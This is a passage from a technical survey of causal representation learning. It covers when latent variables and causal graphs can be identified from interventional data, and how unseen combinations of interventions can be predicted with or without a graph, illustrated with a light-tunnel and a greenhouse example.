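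| Result | Data | Main assumptions | Variables recovered | Graph recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence tests | Undisturbed, with known variables | Faithfulness | Known beforehand | Markov equivalence class |
| Post-nonlinear equations | Undisturbed, with known variables | Form of the equations, outside the exceptions | Known beforehand | Exact |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Undisturbed, plus one perfect intervention per variable | Faithfulness, genericity | Element-wise | Exact |
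| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Two perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | Faithfulness, known number of variables | Element-wise | Exact |
| Varıcı and colleagues, general mixing | Undisturbed, plus two perfect interventions per variable, in unknown pairs | Old and new mechanisms differ almost everywhere | Element-wise | Exact |
| Varici and colleagues, perfect interventions | Undisturbed, plus interventions on unknown groups | Linear mixing, additive noise, varied targets, weak faithfulness | Up to order and scale | Exact |
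| Varici and colleagues, imperfect interventions | Undisturbed, plus interventions on unknown groups | Linear mixing, varied targets | Mixed with ancestors | Transitive closure |
| Lee and colleagues | Undisturbed, plus about log n interventions on unknown groups | Linear mixing and equations, two noise levels | Up to order and scale | Exact |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Before-and-after pairs, with perfect interventions on every variable | Faithfulness, unchanged noise within each pair | Element-wise | Exact |
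| Zhang and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Undisturbed, plus at least one soft intervention per variable | Polynomial mixing, linear interventional faithfulness | Not element-wise | Transitive closure |
| Zhang and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Undisturbed, plus at least one soft intervention per variable | The same, plus Assumption 3 | Not element-wise | Exact |
| *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* | Several general environments | Additive noise | Mixed with some parents | Exact |

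## Can the graph be known while the variables are not?

Several results in the table above recover the exact graph but leave the variables mixed. This is possible because a mixture can take a true variable's place in the graph if it has the same direct causes and the same direct effects.

### Parents that surround a variable

Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, proved such a result for linear systems. Their data come from datasets in which any number of mechanisms may have changed at once, and the analyst doesn't need to know which. For the three dials of the light tunnel, environment k follows

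G := aₖR + noise, θ₁ := bₖG + noise,

where the strengths aₖ and bₖ differ between environments but are never zero. The photographs must be a linear function of the settings. The noises must be independent and have different distributions, and at most one can be Gaussian. If the strengths vary enough and there are at least as many environments as variables, the data determine the graph exactly.

A parent surrounds a variable if it is also a parent of all of that variable's children. Each learned coordinate may mix the true variable with the parents that surround it, but with nothing else. Jin and Syrgkanis call this the surrounded-node ambiguity.

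In the chain R → G → θ₁, red has no parents, so its coordinate is a rescaled copy of red. Green's only parent is red and its only child is the angle. Red is not a parent of the angle, so it doesn't surround green, and green's coordinate is also a rescaled copy of green. The angle has no children, so green automatically surrounds it, and the third coordinate may mix the angle with green.

One such mixture is T = θ₁ + G, which follows the rule T := (1 + bₖ)G + noise, with the same noise as before. The graph is still a chain, and a decoder that subtracts G from T before applying the optics produces exactly the same photographs in every environment.

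The same trick fails for green. Suppose an analyst replaces green with M = G + R. Since G = M − R, the angle now follows θ₁ := bₖM − bₖR + noise, which adds an arrow from red. Using θ₁ + cR as the third coordinate changes this arrow's strength to c − bₖ, which is zero in every environment only if bₖ never changes. Keeping the arrow doesn't work either, because the strengths of the two arrows into the third coordinate always add up to c, and the theorem's conditions rule out such a fixed relation. Differences between the environments therefore rule out M as a replacement for green. If red also affected the angle directly, the graph would already contain the extra arrow, and the data could not distinguish M from G.

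Jin and Syrgkanis turn this reasoning into an algorithm, LiNGCReL. In each environment, it uses linear ICA to express each variable's noise as a weighted sum of the pixels. The angle's noise is proportional to θ₁ − bₖG. Because bₖ varies across environments, the sums for the angle span a two-dimensional space that contains all the mixtures of the angle and green. The sums for green span the mixtures of green and red, while those for red give only red. In general, the sums for a variable with m parents span m + 1 dimensions.

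The algorithm finds the parents by removing known variables from these sums. Removing red from the angle's sums leaves two dimensions, but removing green as well leaves only one, so green is a parent and red isn't. To isolate green, the algorithm intersects green's space, which contains mixtures of green and red, with its child's space, which contains mixtures of the angle and green. The two spaces share only green. The angle has no child to compare it with, so all its mixtures with green remain possible.

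In simulations with five, eight or ten variables, LiNGCReL recovered the exact graph in about 80% of cases, but its performance depended heavily on a threshold for counting dimensions. When a variable had surrounding parents, the learned coordinate was typically far from the true variable but close to some mixture of the variable and those parents, as the theory predicts.

### Why more soft interventions don't help

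Better algorithms can't remove this ambiguity. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that for every linear system meeting their conditions, another system with the same graph fits the data equally well but mixes each variable with all its surrounding parents. This holds even if each environment changes only one mechanism. They prove the same for nonlinear mechanisms and mixing functions when all the interventions are soft, even under faithfulness.

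A perfect intervention on the angle would distinguish θ₁ from T = θ₁ + G. It would make θ₁ independent of green, but T would still depend on green, so no perfect intervention on T could have produced the same data.

A soft intervention can't rule out the rival model, even if it is arbitrarily close to a perfect one. Suppose an experimenter weakens the arrow from green to the angle to a strength of 0.001. In the rival model, the arrow's strength is then 1.001, and if we know only that the intervention was soft, we have no reason to prefer the smaller number. We can reject the rival only if we know that the experimenter cut the arrow completely, so a perfect intervention adds an assumption as well as data.

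General environments do have the advantage that fewer are needed. One per variable is enough for the theorem, whereas with soft interventions on one variable at a time, the number needed in the worst case is proportional to the square of the number of variables.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, first published at a 2025 conference, extends the result to any smooth, invertible mixing function. In its main theorem, the mechanisms are nonlinear with additive Gaussian noise. The proof looks for variables without children. In the chain, the angle appears in the log density only through the term

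−(θ₁ − f(g))² / 2σ².

The second derivative of this term with respect to θ₁ is always −1/σ², so the third derivative is zero. Green also appears inside the function f, so if f is curved, the second derivative with respect to green varies with the settings. This difference identifies the angle as the last variable in the chain. Its parents are the variables that remain dependent on it given all the others. The proof then repeats the argument without the angle.

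Unlike conditional independences, which are symmetric, these third derivatives contain information about direction. But using them with an unknown mixing function takes far more data. The paper's conditions require more than a dozen environments for the three dials, compared with three in the linear theorem, and the surrounded-node ambiguity still remains.

### A graph without a representation

All these methods give the analyst at least a mixed version of each variable. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) shows how to learn a graph over hidden variables without estimating the variables themselves. It assumes that the hidden variables affect the measurements and that the measurements don't affect one another. The relations can be noisy and nonlinear. The data include an undisturbed dataset and data from one perfect intervention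 on each hidden variable, but the analyst doesn't know which variable each intervention targets or how many hidden variables there are.

The method uses only the dependences between measurements. In the greenhouse, sensors 1 and 2 respond to the temperature, and sensors 3 and 4 to the humidity. Suppose the heaters dry the air, so temperature affects humidity. All four sensors are dependent in the undisturbed data, and they stay dependent when someone sets the temperature at random. When someone sets the humidity at random, the two pairs become independent of each other, but the sensors within each pair remain dependent. The largest groups whose sensors are all dependent on one another in every dataset are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The analyst concludes that there are two hidden variables, and that an arrow links them because the pairs are dependent in the undisturbed data.

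She can't tell whether temperature affects humidity or humidity affects temperature. The dataset in which the pairs become independent could come from an intervention on humidity in the first case or on temperature in the second. Jiang and Aragam call an arrow isolated if its cause has no parents and its effect has no other parent. They prove that patterns of independence can determine the direction of every arrow except isolated ones, even when the intervention targets are unknown.

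This exception can affect several arrows, because reversing one isolated arrow can make another one isolated. If the hidden variables form the chain R → G → θ₁, we can reverse the first arrow to get a fork, and then the second to get the reversed chain. All three graphs produce the same collection of patterns, so we learn no more about direction from the interventions than from undisturbed readings of the dials. If red also affects the angle directly, the angle has two parents, and only the arrow between red and green remains ambiguous.

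A group of sensors can also stay dependent in every dataset even though no hidden variable directly affects all of them. Suppose hidden variable A affects B and, separately, C affects D. One sensor responds to A and C, and another to B and D. Any single intervention cuts at most one of the two routes, so the sensors stay dependent. Jiang and Aragam call such a group an imaginary subset, and their main theorem assumes that there are none. They prove that this assumption holds if only one hidden variable has no parents. They can also handle imaginary subsets if every hidden variable has at least one sensor that responds to it alone.

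The method suits separate sensors better than photographs. If every pixel depends on every hidden variable, the pixels stay dependent on one another in every dataset, so there are no separate groups to find. In simulations where each hidden variable had its own sensor, the learned graph had an average of 0.01 wrong arrows with two hidden variables and five sensors, and 2.35 with four hidden variables and eight sensors.

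### When the graph comes first

*Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) studies how much a known graph helps in finding the variables. It assumes that the analyst knows the graph and the target of every intervention, but not the mixing function or the mechanisms, both of which can be nonlinear.

Even when the graph is known, the analyst needs experiments to identify the variables. Liang and colleagues prove that undisturbed data and one perfect intervention per variable identify every variable up to its scale, if the interventions satisfy interventional discrepancy, the condition on slopes described earlier. When the graph and the intervention targets are both unknown, von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem for more than two variables requires two perfect interventions per variable.

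The guarantee fails if the operators never intervene on a variable that has a parent. Suppose they intervene on red and green but never on the angle. The coordinate T = θ₁ + G then has the same parent as the angle, and its mechanism also stays the same in every dataset. Knowing the graph doesn't help, because T fits the same graph. If the graph has no arrows, the operators can leave out interventions on at most one variable.

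The table below gives Liang and colleagues' results for the chain, assuming that the interventions differ enough from one another. Each cell lists the true settings that the learned coordinate may contain.

| Data | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One imperfect intervention per dial | R | R, G | R, G, θ₁ |
| One intervention each on red and green, six imperfect ones on the angle | R | G | G, θ₁ |
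| One perfect intervention on red, three on green and the angle together | R | G, θ₁ | G, θ₁ |
| One perfect intervention per dial | R | G | θ₁ |

Six imperfect interventions on the angle leave exactly the surrounded-node ambiguity. Additional soft interventions remove red from the third coordinate but can't remove green.

In practice, the graph also helps an algorithm find the variables. Liang and colleagues trained one normalizing flow with the correct graph and another that assumed there were no arrows. The second recovered the variables less accurately, and the gap widened as the causal dependence between the variables grew stronger. If the graph is unknown, one could try every candidate, but there are 25 possible graphs for three variables and 29,281 for five. Von Kügelgen and colleagues did this for two variables, trying different intervention targets as well. The model with the correct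 graph and targets fitted new data best in most cases, and it was the only one that reliably recovered the variables.

Hidden common causes complicate this use of the graph. Suppose an unrecorded fluctuation in the power supply affects both red and green, and the operators then set red at random. This changes the distribution of red, but it also changes how green relates to red, because red no longer varies with the power supply. The ratio of the new density to the old one is

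p̃(r) p(g | do(r)) / p(r) p(g | r).

Because of the fluctuation, the terms for green generally don't cancel, so the ratio doesn't isolate red as it otherwise would. Comparing two different perfect interventions on red avoids the problem, because p(g | do(r)) is the same in both and cancels.

*Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems* (Li, Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) assumes a known causal graph, which may include hidden common causes, and data from several domains. It gives graphical criteria for deciding whether particular variables can be separated from particular others, without requiring that every variable be fully separated from the rest. It also gives an algorithm that maps which separations the data and the graph allow.

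### New combinations of old interventions

A graph like the one Jiang and Aragam learn supports only qualitative predictions. If we know the arrow from temperature to humidity, we can predict that heating will change the humidity sensors' readings, but not by how much. Mixed variables allow more than qualitative predictions because they come with a decoder and a full set of learned mechanisms.

Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that such a model can predict the effects of new combinations of the soft interventions in its training data, as long as the combined interventions have different targets. The procedure follows the truncated factorisation, except that the targets' factors are replaced with altered ones instead of deleted. The analyst takes each target's altered mechanism from the dataset where that target was changed, multiplies these by the other variables' undisturbed mechanisms,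 and passes samples from the resulting distribution through the decoder.

In the earlier example, V₂ := V₁² + N, with V₁ and N standard Gaussian, and one intervention raises the variance of V₁ from 1 to 4. Suppose another intervention adds 1 to V₂, and nobody has tried the two together. In the true model, V₂ has mean 4 + 1 = 5 under both.

Suppose a method has learned W = V₁ + V₂ as its second variable. In the learned model, W := V₁ + V₁² + N, and the second intervention adds 1 to W. When both interventions are applied together, W = V₁ + V₁² + N + 1. The decoder subtracts V₁, leaving V₁² + N + 1, which is the value of V₂ in the true model. The learned model therefore predicts the whole distribution of the images correctly, although W is not a causal variable of the real system.

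This works because the mixing only adds an earlier variable to a later one. Once we know V₁, V₂ and W determine each other, so every mechanism for V₂ corresponds to one for W. Replacing the old mechanism with the new one therefore has the same effect in either model. The graph's transitive closure is enough for this argument, since it gives the same product as the exact graph.

The guarantee doesn't cover two interventions on the same target. If one drug doubles a gene's activity and another adds a fixed amount, the separate datasets don't show whether the doubling comes first or whether the drugs interfere with each other. Even with different targets, the guarantee assumes infinite data. In the example, V₁ falls outside the range from −3 to 3 in only 0.3% of cases in the dataset with the intervention on V₂, but in 13% of cases under both interventions. A model trained on a limited sample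 has to extrapolate outside that range.

### What the mixing costs

The two models give different results when someone sets the second variable to a fixed value. If the second variable is V₂, setting it to 0 produces (V₁, V₂) = (V₁, 0). If it is W = V₁ + V₂, setting it to 0 makes V₂ equal to −V₁, which produces (V₁, −V₁). The variance of V₂ is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Any later variable that depends on V₂ would also respond differently.

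Both models fit all the training data and predict the same result for the new combination. An intervention that is perfect in one model is soft in the other, where the second variable still depends on the first. An analyst who wants to know the effect of holding V₂ fixed would therefore need a perfect intervention on V₂ in the training data, or some other way to remove V₁ from the coordinate.

Some changes in intervention strength remain well defined even when the variables are mixed. If an intervention adds 1 to V₂, it also adds 1 to W, and doubling the shift has the same effect in both models. The theory of Zhang and colleagues leaves only linear ambiguities, so an analyst can ask for "twice the shift seen in training" without knowing the true variable. After nonlinear mixing, the same request could mean different things in different models.

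### What full identification leaves open

Even perfect interventions don't reveal a variable's scale. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.1 that more interventional data can't solve this. If we rescale each variable separately, every intervention on the original variables matches an intervention on the rescaled ones that changes the same number of variables and produces the same images. An analyst who learns the cube of the green brightness therefore can't tell which value of her coordinate corresponds to a brightness of 150.

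She can still specify an intervention by example. If she has a photograph in which the green light has the brightness she wants, she can set the green coordinate to the value her encoder gives for that photograph and predict the result. This works on any scale, because the encoder and decoder use the same one. To state the result as an angle in degrees, she would need some photographs with known angles.

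The strength of each arrow does not depend on the variables' scale. To measure the strength of an arrow Vᵢ → Vⱼ, von Kügelgen and colleagues cut it and give Vⱼ an independent draw from Vᵢ's distribution instead of Vᵢ's actual value. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original joint distribution and the new one, which measures how easily data from the first can be told apart from data from the second.

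In model A from the engineer's example, Z₁ is a standard Gaussian variable and Z₂ := Z₁ + N₂, with independent noise of variance 1. Cutting the arrow makes Z₁ and Z₂ independent but leaves the distribution of each unchanged. The divergence is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. Here ρ² is 1/2, so the strength is 0.5 bits. If we replace Z₂ with 10Z₂, the slope from Z₁ rises from 1 to 10, but the strength is still 0.5 bits. The same is true if we replace Z₂ with its cube. Theorem 4.2 of von Kügelgen and colleagues proves this invariance for every arrow in every graph.

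Mixing does not preserve the strength of an influence. If the second variable is Z₁ + Z₂, it equals 2Z₁ + N₂, and the strength rises to about 1.16 bits. If it is Z₂ − Z₁, the strength is zero. Influence strengths computed from a representation identified only up to ancestors may therefore be artefacts of the mixing.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest using the strengths to find out how mechanisms differ between experiments. The strengths are less useful for predicting the outcome of a particular intervention, because they don't show whether raising the cause raises or lowers the effect. They also depend on how much the cause normally varies, so a dial that the operators rarely move has a low strength even if moving it would change the image dramatically.

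### Arrows between blocks

If a method recovers variables only in blocks, we can draw a coarser graph with one node per block. Liang and colleagues show how to obtain such blocks from interventions on several variables at once. In the third row of the table above, the operators set green and the angle together in three different ways, ignoring red each time. This yields one coordinate for red and a block of two coordinates for green and the angle.

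The coarse graph has an arrow from one block to another if any variable in the first is a parent of any variable in the second. Here it is R → {G, θ₁}. If the coarse graph has no loops and the system has no hidden common causes, the conditional distribution of each block given its parent blocks is the product of its members' mechanisms:

p(v_B | v_pa(B)) = ∏ p(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all i in B.

Setting every variable in a block removes this whole product and leaves the factors of the other blocks unchanged. The truncated factorisation therefore works for blocks as it does for single variables, even if the coordinates inside each block are mixed. The analyst can again choose the new setting by copying the values of the whole block from a photograph.

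A poor choice of blocks can make this impossible. Suppose we put red and the angle in one block and green in the other. Red affects green and green affects the angle, so the coarse graph has arrows in both directions. If we drop the arrow from green to the block, the model predicts that holding green at 150 leaves the average angle at 24 degrees, when it actually raises it to 40. If we drop the arrow from the block to green, the model predicts the angle correctly but also predicts, wrongly, that red becomes brighter.

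The coarse graph also can't predict the effect of changing part of a block. If green and the angle are mixed together, we can't specify an intervention that changes green and lets the angle respond. Replacing a block with a single summary number can also make an intervention's effect ambiguous. Suppose a light meter reads R + 2G, and an analyst summarises the two lights by their total brightness, R + G. Setting the total to 150 could produce any reading from 150, if all the light is red, to 300, if it is all green. The summary has a well-defined effect on the reading only if the reading depends on the total and not on how it is split between the two lights.

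Hidden common causes are less of a problem when they affect only one block. If fluctuations in the power supply influence red and green, and both are in the same block, that influence is already part of the block's joint distribution. Setting the whole block overrides it, and setting any other block leaves it unchanged. If red and green are in different blocks, the fluctuations create a dependence between them that disappears when someone sets red, so the coarse graph gives the wrong effect of setting red on green.

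## Can new interventions be predicted without a graph?

Several methods predict unseen interventions without a graph. They refute the early claim of Yao and colleagues that graph learning is essential for such predictions, if we take that claim literally. Each method replaces the graph with an assumption about what interventions do, and that assumption determines which new interventions it can predict.

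### Turning a dial further than before

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, consider an analyst who controls some external actions A, such as the voltages supplied to a machine. The actions move hidden variables Z, which determine both an observation X and an outcome Y:

Z := MA + N, X := g(Z), Y := ℓ(Z) + U.

The matrix M and the functions g and ℓ are unknown. The training data cover a limited range of actions, and the analyst wants to predict the average outcome of an action outside that range.

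The main condition is that the actions have a linear effect on the hidden variables Z, although ℓ can be nonlinear. The actions must be able to move Z in every direction, so there must be at least as many actions as hidden variables. They must also be independent of the noises N and U, as they would be if the analyst chose them at random. N must be able to take any value, and g must be invertible. N and U may depend on each other, so other hidden factors can affect both Z and Y.

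Predicting Y directly from A doesn't work for actions outside the training range. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that two systems of this form can have the same average outcome for every action in that range but different average outcomes outside it. The hidden variables help because they vary more than the actions do. Suppose Z := A + N, where N is a standard Gaussian and the training actions range from −1 to 1. Z is near 3 in some observations, even though no action is above 1. These observations contain information about the outcome when Z is near 3, which the analyst needs to predict the effect of setting A to 3.

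She can't simply average the outcomes at each value of Z, because of the hidden factors. Suppose A and N both have variance 1 and Y := Z + N. The best straight-line prediction of Y from Z is then 1.5 × Z, which gives an average outcome of 6 when A is set to 4. The correct average is 4. To avoid this error, she first predicts Z from A and keeps the residual, which is N. She then fits Y as the sum of a function of Z and a function of N, which separates the effect of Z from that of the hidden factors. Economists call this the control function method. The prediction for a new action a* is the average of ℓ(Ma* + N) over the observed values of N.

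All this assumes that she can see Z. If she can't, Theorem 4 of the paper shows that it is enough for her encoder to recover Z up to an affine map, which means that it outputs HZ + c for some invertible matrix H and constant c. Suppose it outputs 2Z + 5. She finds that the output rises by 2 for each unit of A, and she learns the outcome as a function of 2Z + 5. When she predicts a new action, the 2 and the 5 cancel out. With several hidden variables, H may mix them all together. Her prediction is still correct in that case, even though she hasn't identified any individual causal variable or any arrow between two of them.

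To find such an encoder, Saengkyongam and colleagues require its average output to change linearly with the action. For example, if Z := A + N, an encoder that outputs Z³ has an average output of a³ + 3a at action a. This is not linear in a, so the requirement excludes that encoder. They prove that under some regularity conditions, any encoder that meets this requirement and loses no information recovers Z up to an affine map. One condition is that the actions cover a continuous region, which excludes on/off interventions such as gene knockouts.

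In the paper's simulations, the encoder recovered the hidden variables with an R² close to 1 when the actions had a strong effect, while ordinary autoencoders scored much lower. A second set of simulations, with 2, 4 or 10 actions, trained the method on actions between −1 and 1 and tested it on actions between −3 and −1. The method's errors were far smaller than those of a neural network that predicted Y directly from A, and about as small as when the method was given the true Z.

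The method predicts only the effects of changing A. Saengkyongam and colleagues don't require their equations to be correct about interventions on Z itself, which they consider ill-defined because Z is hidden.

### Adding up perturbations

von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, cover on/off interventions and predict the whole distribution of the observations. A label a records which perturbations the experimenter applied. The label (1, 0, 1), for instance, means the first and third of three. The model is

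Z := Z_base + Wa, X := f(Z),

where Z_base is the unperturbed state and each column of W is the shift that one perturbation causes.

Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that f is smooth and invertible, that Z_base is Gaussian, and that the number of hidden variables is known. It also assumes that the shifts in the training data, measured from a reference condition, span the whole latent space. Under these conditions, the data determine the hidden variables and the observed shifts up to a rotation or reflection, once we put the variables in standard units.

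The mixing function cancels from the ratio of two datasets' densities, as in the proofs for perfect interventions. If two Gaussians differ only in their means, the logarithm of their density ratio is a linear function of z. Any map from the true variables to the learned ones must preserve these linear functions, and if the shifts point in enough different directions, only affine maps can. The standard units then restrict these maps to rotations and reflections.

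Theorem 4.7 guarantees that the data determine the distribution of X under a new perturbation if the new label, measured from the reference, is a weighted sum of the training labels measured in the same way. With 20 perturbations, 21 datasets (one unperturbed and one for each perturbation) are enough to predict more than a million combinations. The guarantee also covers new doses if the label records the dose and the shift is proportional to it.

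Identifying the representation is not enough to predict every perturbation, as their Example 4.9 shows. The example has two hidden variables and three perturbations, with shifts of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The training data contain the unperturbed condition and the first two perturbations, whose shifts span the latent space, so Theorem 4.1 applies. The third shift is the sum of the first two, but the analyst cannot know this because the third perturbation's label, (0, 0, 1), is not a weighted sum of the first two labels, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

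To solve this problem, the analyst needs prior knowledge about the third perturbation itself. A causal graph over the hidden variables would not help, because it doesn't show which variables that perturbation affects. In Example 4.10, von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues describe each perturbation by four numbers, which might come from the biological literature. The descriptions are (1, 1, 1, 1) for the first perturbation, (1, −1, −1, 1) for the second and (1.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2) for the third. The third description is the first plus 0.2 times the second, which makes a prediction possible.

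The prediction is correct only if the shifts are linear in the descriptions. For these descriptions, linearity implies that the third perturbation shifts the hidden variables by (1, 0.2). If its true shift were still (1, 1), as in Example 4.9, the model would predict the wrong distribution with high confidence.

### Why the arrows drop out

The hidden variables in this model may well affect one another. Suppose they follow the linear SCM

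Z := BZ + N + Sa,

where B contains the strengths of the arrows and S records where each perturbation enters the system. Solving for Z gives

Z = (I − B)⁻¹(N + Sa) = (I − B)⁻¹N + (I − B)⁻¹Sa.

The first term is the unperturbed state, and the second is a shift of the form Wa, with W = (I − B)⁻¹S. Each column of W gives the full effect of one perturbation, including its effects on downstream variables. The analyst can therefore predict a new combination of perturbations by adding columns of W, without separating B from S. Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues prove this for the case where S is the identity matrix. Their result also allows feedback loops that die out and hidden common causes, both of which most graph-learning methods exclude.

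Suppose Z₁ := N₁ and Z₂ := Z₁ + N₂, where both noises have mean 0 and variance 1. Shifting Z₁ by 1 moves the means from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because Z₂ includes Z₁. Shifting Z₂ by 1 moves them from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Applying both shifts together moves them to (1, 2), which is the sum of the two separate effects.

The learned variables may be very different from the causal ones. In the standard units of Theorem 4.1, they are a rotation or reflection of N₁ and N₂, so the method may return the noises themselves and a decoder that adds the first to the second. This is the "spurious ICA solution" from the first section. Its graph is wrong because the decoder contains the causal effect that the arrow should represent, but it predicts every combination of shifts correctly. Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues note that recovering the graph would require further assumptions, for example that each perturbation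 shifts only one variable.

They also remark that the match between additive shifts and interventions in an SCM, at least in this simple form, seems to hold only when the SCM is linear. This is true if Z has to stand for the causal variables. Suppose Z₂ := Z₁² + N₂. Shifting Z₁ by 1 raises the mean of Z₂ from 1 to 2, but shifting it by 2 raises the mean to 5, so the effects aren't additive. However, the noises still shift additively, and the decoder can include the square. If the noises are Gaussian, the model with the noises as its hidden variables meets the conditions of both theorems, so the analyst can predict new combinations of shifts in this nonlinear system without a graph.

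The method fails for perfect interventions. If the experimenter in the linear example shifts Z₁ by 1 and also sets Z₂ to 0, the means are (1, 0). Setting Z₂ to 0 on its own leaves the means at (0, 0), so its separate effect is zero. Adding the separate effects therefore gives the wrong prediction, (1, 1).

The sum is wrong because shifting Z₁ also shifts Z₂ through the arrow between them, and the second intervention cuts that arrow. The matrix W doesn't record how much of the effect came through each path. The additive model also can't represent the second intervention, which removes all the variation in Z₂ instead of shifting Z₂. If the analyst knows the variables and the graph, the truncated factorisation gives the correct answer.

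### Multiplying densities instead of adding shifts

A different rule can handle some perfect interventions. Suppose that instead of setting Z₂ to 0, the experimenter draws it from a standard Gaussian, regardless of Z₁. Its mean is again 0, so adding the effects on the means still gives the wrong answer of (1, 1). Now write p₀ for the undisturbed density, p₁ for the density after the shift in Z₁, and p₂ for the density after the intervention on Z₂. The density under both interventions is

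p₁₂ = p₁ × p₂ / p₀.

This follows from splitting each density into mechanisms. The shift replaces p(z₁) with p̃(z₁), and the other intervention replaces p(z₂ | z₁) with q(z₂). Multiplying p₁ by p₂ and dividing by p₀ cancels both old mechanisms and leaves p̃(z₁) × q(z₂), which has the correct means of (1, 0).

The analyst only needs to know that the two interventions change different mechanisms, not which variable causes the other. The formula also works on the densities of the images, because the mixing function multiplies each density by the same factor, and one copy of this factor remains in the result. With unlimited data, she could therefore predict the new combination without learning either the variables or the graph. In practice, image densities are very hard to estimate, and a good representation could make this easier. The same formula gives the new combinations that Zhang and colleagues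 predict from mixed variables.

Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues developed this idea into a general method in *Intervention Generalization* (2023). Their interventional factor model writes the density of the data as a product of unknown factors, and the analyst states which interventions affect each factor. A causal graph without hidden variables gives such a model, with one factor for each mechanism, but the factors can also describe systems with feedback loops. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues point out that which predictions are possible depends only on how the interventions are grouped, not on how the measured variables are divided among the factors.

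Suppose there are three interventions, and the second shares one factor with the first and another with the third. Then

p₁₂₃ ∝ p₁₂ × p₂₃ / p₂,

so the analyst can predict the triple intervention from two pairs and a single. If every pair of interventions shares a factor but no factor involves all three, she needs all the smaller combinations:

p₁₂₃ ∝ (p₀ × p₁₂ × p₁₃ × p₂₃) / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃).

If one factor involves all three, no formula of this kind exists. In general, finding the right products and ratios means solving a system of linear equations for the exponents.

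These formulas require all the datasets to have the same support, meaning that the same data values are possible in each. Holding Z₂ at exactly 0 violates this condition, so the formula covers the randomised intervention but not the fixed one. The method also treats each level of an intervention as a separate category, so it cannot predict the effect of a new level.

Hidden common causes that can't be recovered from the data can also limit prediction without a graph. If such a cause affects both Z₁ and Z₂, the observed density is an average over its values, and interventions on Z₁ and Z₂ generally no longer affect separate factors. The analyst would then need data from intervening on both variables together.

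The grouping is causal knowledge, though weaker than a graph. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues suggest basing it on known physical connections in the system or learning it from data. Learning it requires an assumption similar to faithfulness, because independences in the tested conditions may not hold in untested ones.

They tested the method on simulators fitted to two biological datasets, one on signalling proteins in cells and the other on gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli*. They trained on the baseline and single interventions in both cases, using four interventions to predict the other 11 combinations for the proteins and ten to predict all 45 pairs for the genes. A model with the correct causal graph did best when the simulator was also based on that graph. When the gene simulator was based on factors, the graph model became much less accurate, while the accuracy of one version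 of the factor model stayed stable. A standard machine-learning method with no causal structure did surprisingly well on the genes, where the effects of the interventions were close to additive. Such effects were less common in the protein data.

### A condition for extrapolation

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) brings the additive shifts and the density ratios into one framework. Its models have the structure A → Λ → C → X. An attribute A, such as an intervention label, selects a modulator Λ. The modulator determines the distribution of the hidden variables C, which generate the observation X. In a causal system, the modulator is the set of mechanisms in force.

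The central quantity is the attribute potential, the change in the log density of the hidden variables between a reference attribute a₀ and another attribute a:

log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀).

Suppose two models fit all the training data equally well. Under the paper's conditions, some map τ turns the hidden variables of one model into those of the other and preserves all the observed potentials. By Theorem 3, the two models agree about a new attribute exactly when τ also preserves that attribute's potential.

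If the modulator can be any function of the attribute, a model's prediction for a new attribute can change while everything about the old ones stays the same. Predicting new interventions therefore requires an assumption that ties new potentials to observed ones. Theorem 4 assumes that the potentials, apart from a constant, are linear in some known description of the attributes. The training data then determine the result for any new attribute whose description is a weighted sum of observed descriptions, with weights that add up to 1.

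Both earlier rules are examples of this. For Gaussian shifts, the potential is linear in the shift, which gives Theorem 4.7 of von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues. For interventions on different mechanisms, the potentials add, because taking logarithms turns products and ratios of densities into sums and differences.

Yi and colleagues also apply the theorem to perturbations that interact. If at most two perturbations interact at a time, data on the baseline, each perturbation alone and each pair determine all larger combinations. For 20 perturbations, this takes 211 datasets instead of 1,048,576. The framework requires every hidden state to remain possible under every attribute, so, like the factor models, it excludes interventions that hold a variable at a fixed value.

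### The decoder has to extrapolate too

The theorems assume unlimited data. With a limited sample, the decoder may have to handle values that did not occur in training, as the engineer's did. Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues simulated the three shifts of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with all three perturbations in the training data. Combining the first and second moves the hidden variables to (1, 1), which the third perturbation already covered in training, and the model's prediction was accurate. Combining the first and third moves them to (2, 1), mostly outside the training region. The model shifted the hidden variables correctly, but its decoder had not been trained to produce observations there, and the predicted distribution did not fully match the true one.

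Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, solve a version of this problem by assuming that an image is a sum of separate contributions, one from each block of hidden variables:

f(z) = Σ f_B(z_B), summed over the blocks B.

With two blocks, write x(z₁, z₂) for the image that belongs to the values z₁ and z₂. Under this assumption,

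x(1, 1) = x(1, 0) + x(0, 1) − x(0, 0),

so three observed images determine a fourth that nobody has seen. Without the assumption, the true image could contain an extra term z₁ × z₂, which is zero in the three observed images but not in the fourth.

The additive form also helps to find the variables. If each contribution is sufficiently nonlinear and invertible, and the training values form one connected region, any additive model that perfectly reconstructs the images also recovers each block. The blocks may depend on one another in almost any way, and no interventions are needed. The decoder is then correct for any combination of block values, as long as each value occurred somewhere in training. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation. They stress that separating the variables does not guarantee this, because two decoders can match on all the training data but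 differ elsewhere.

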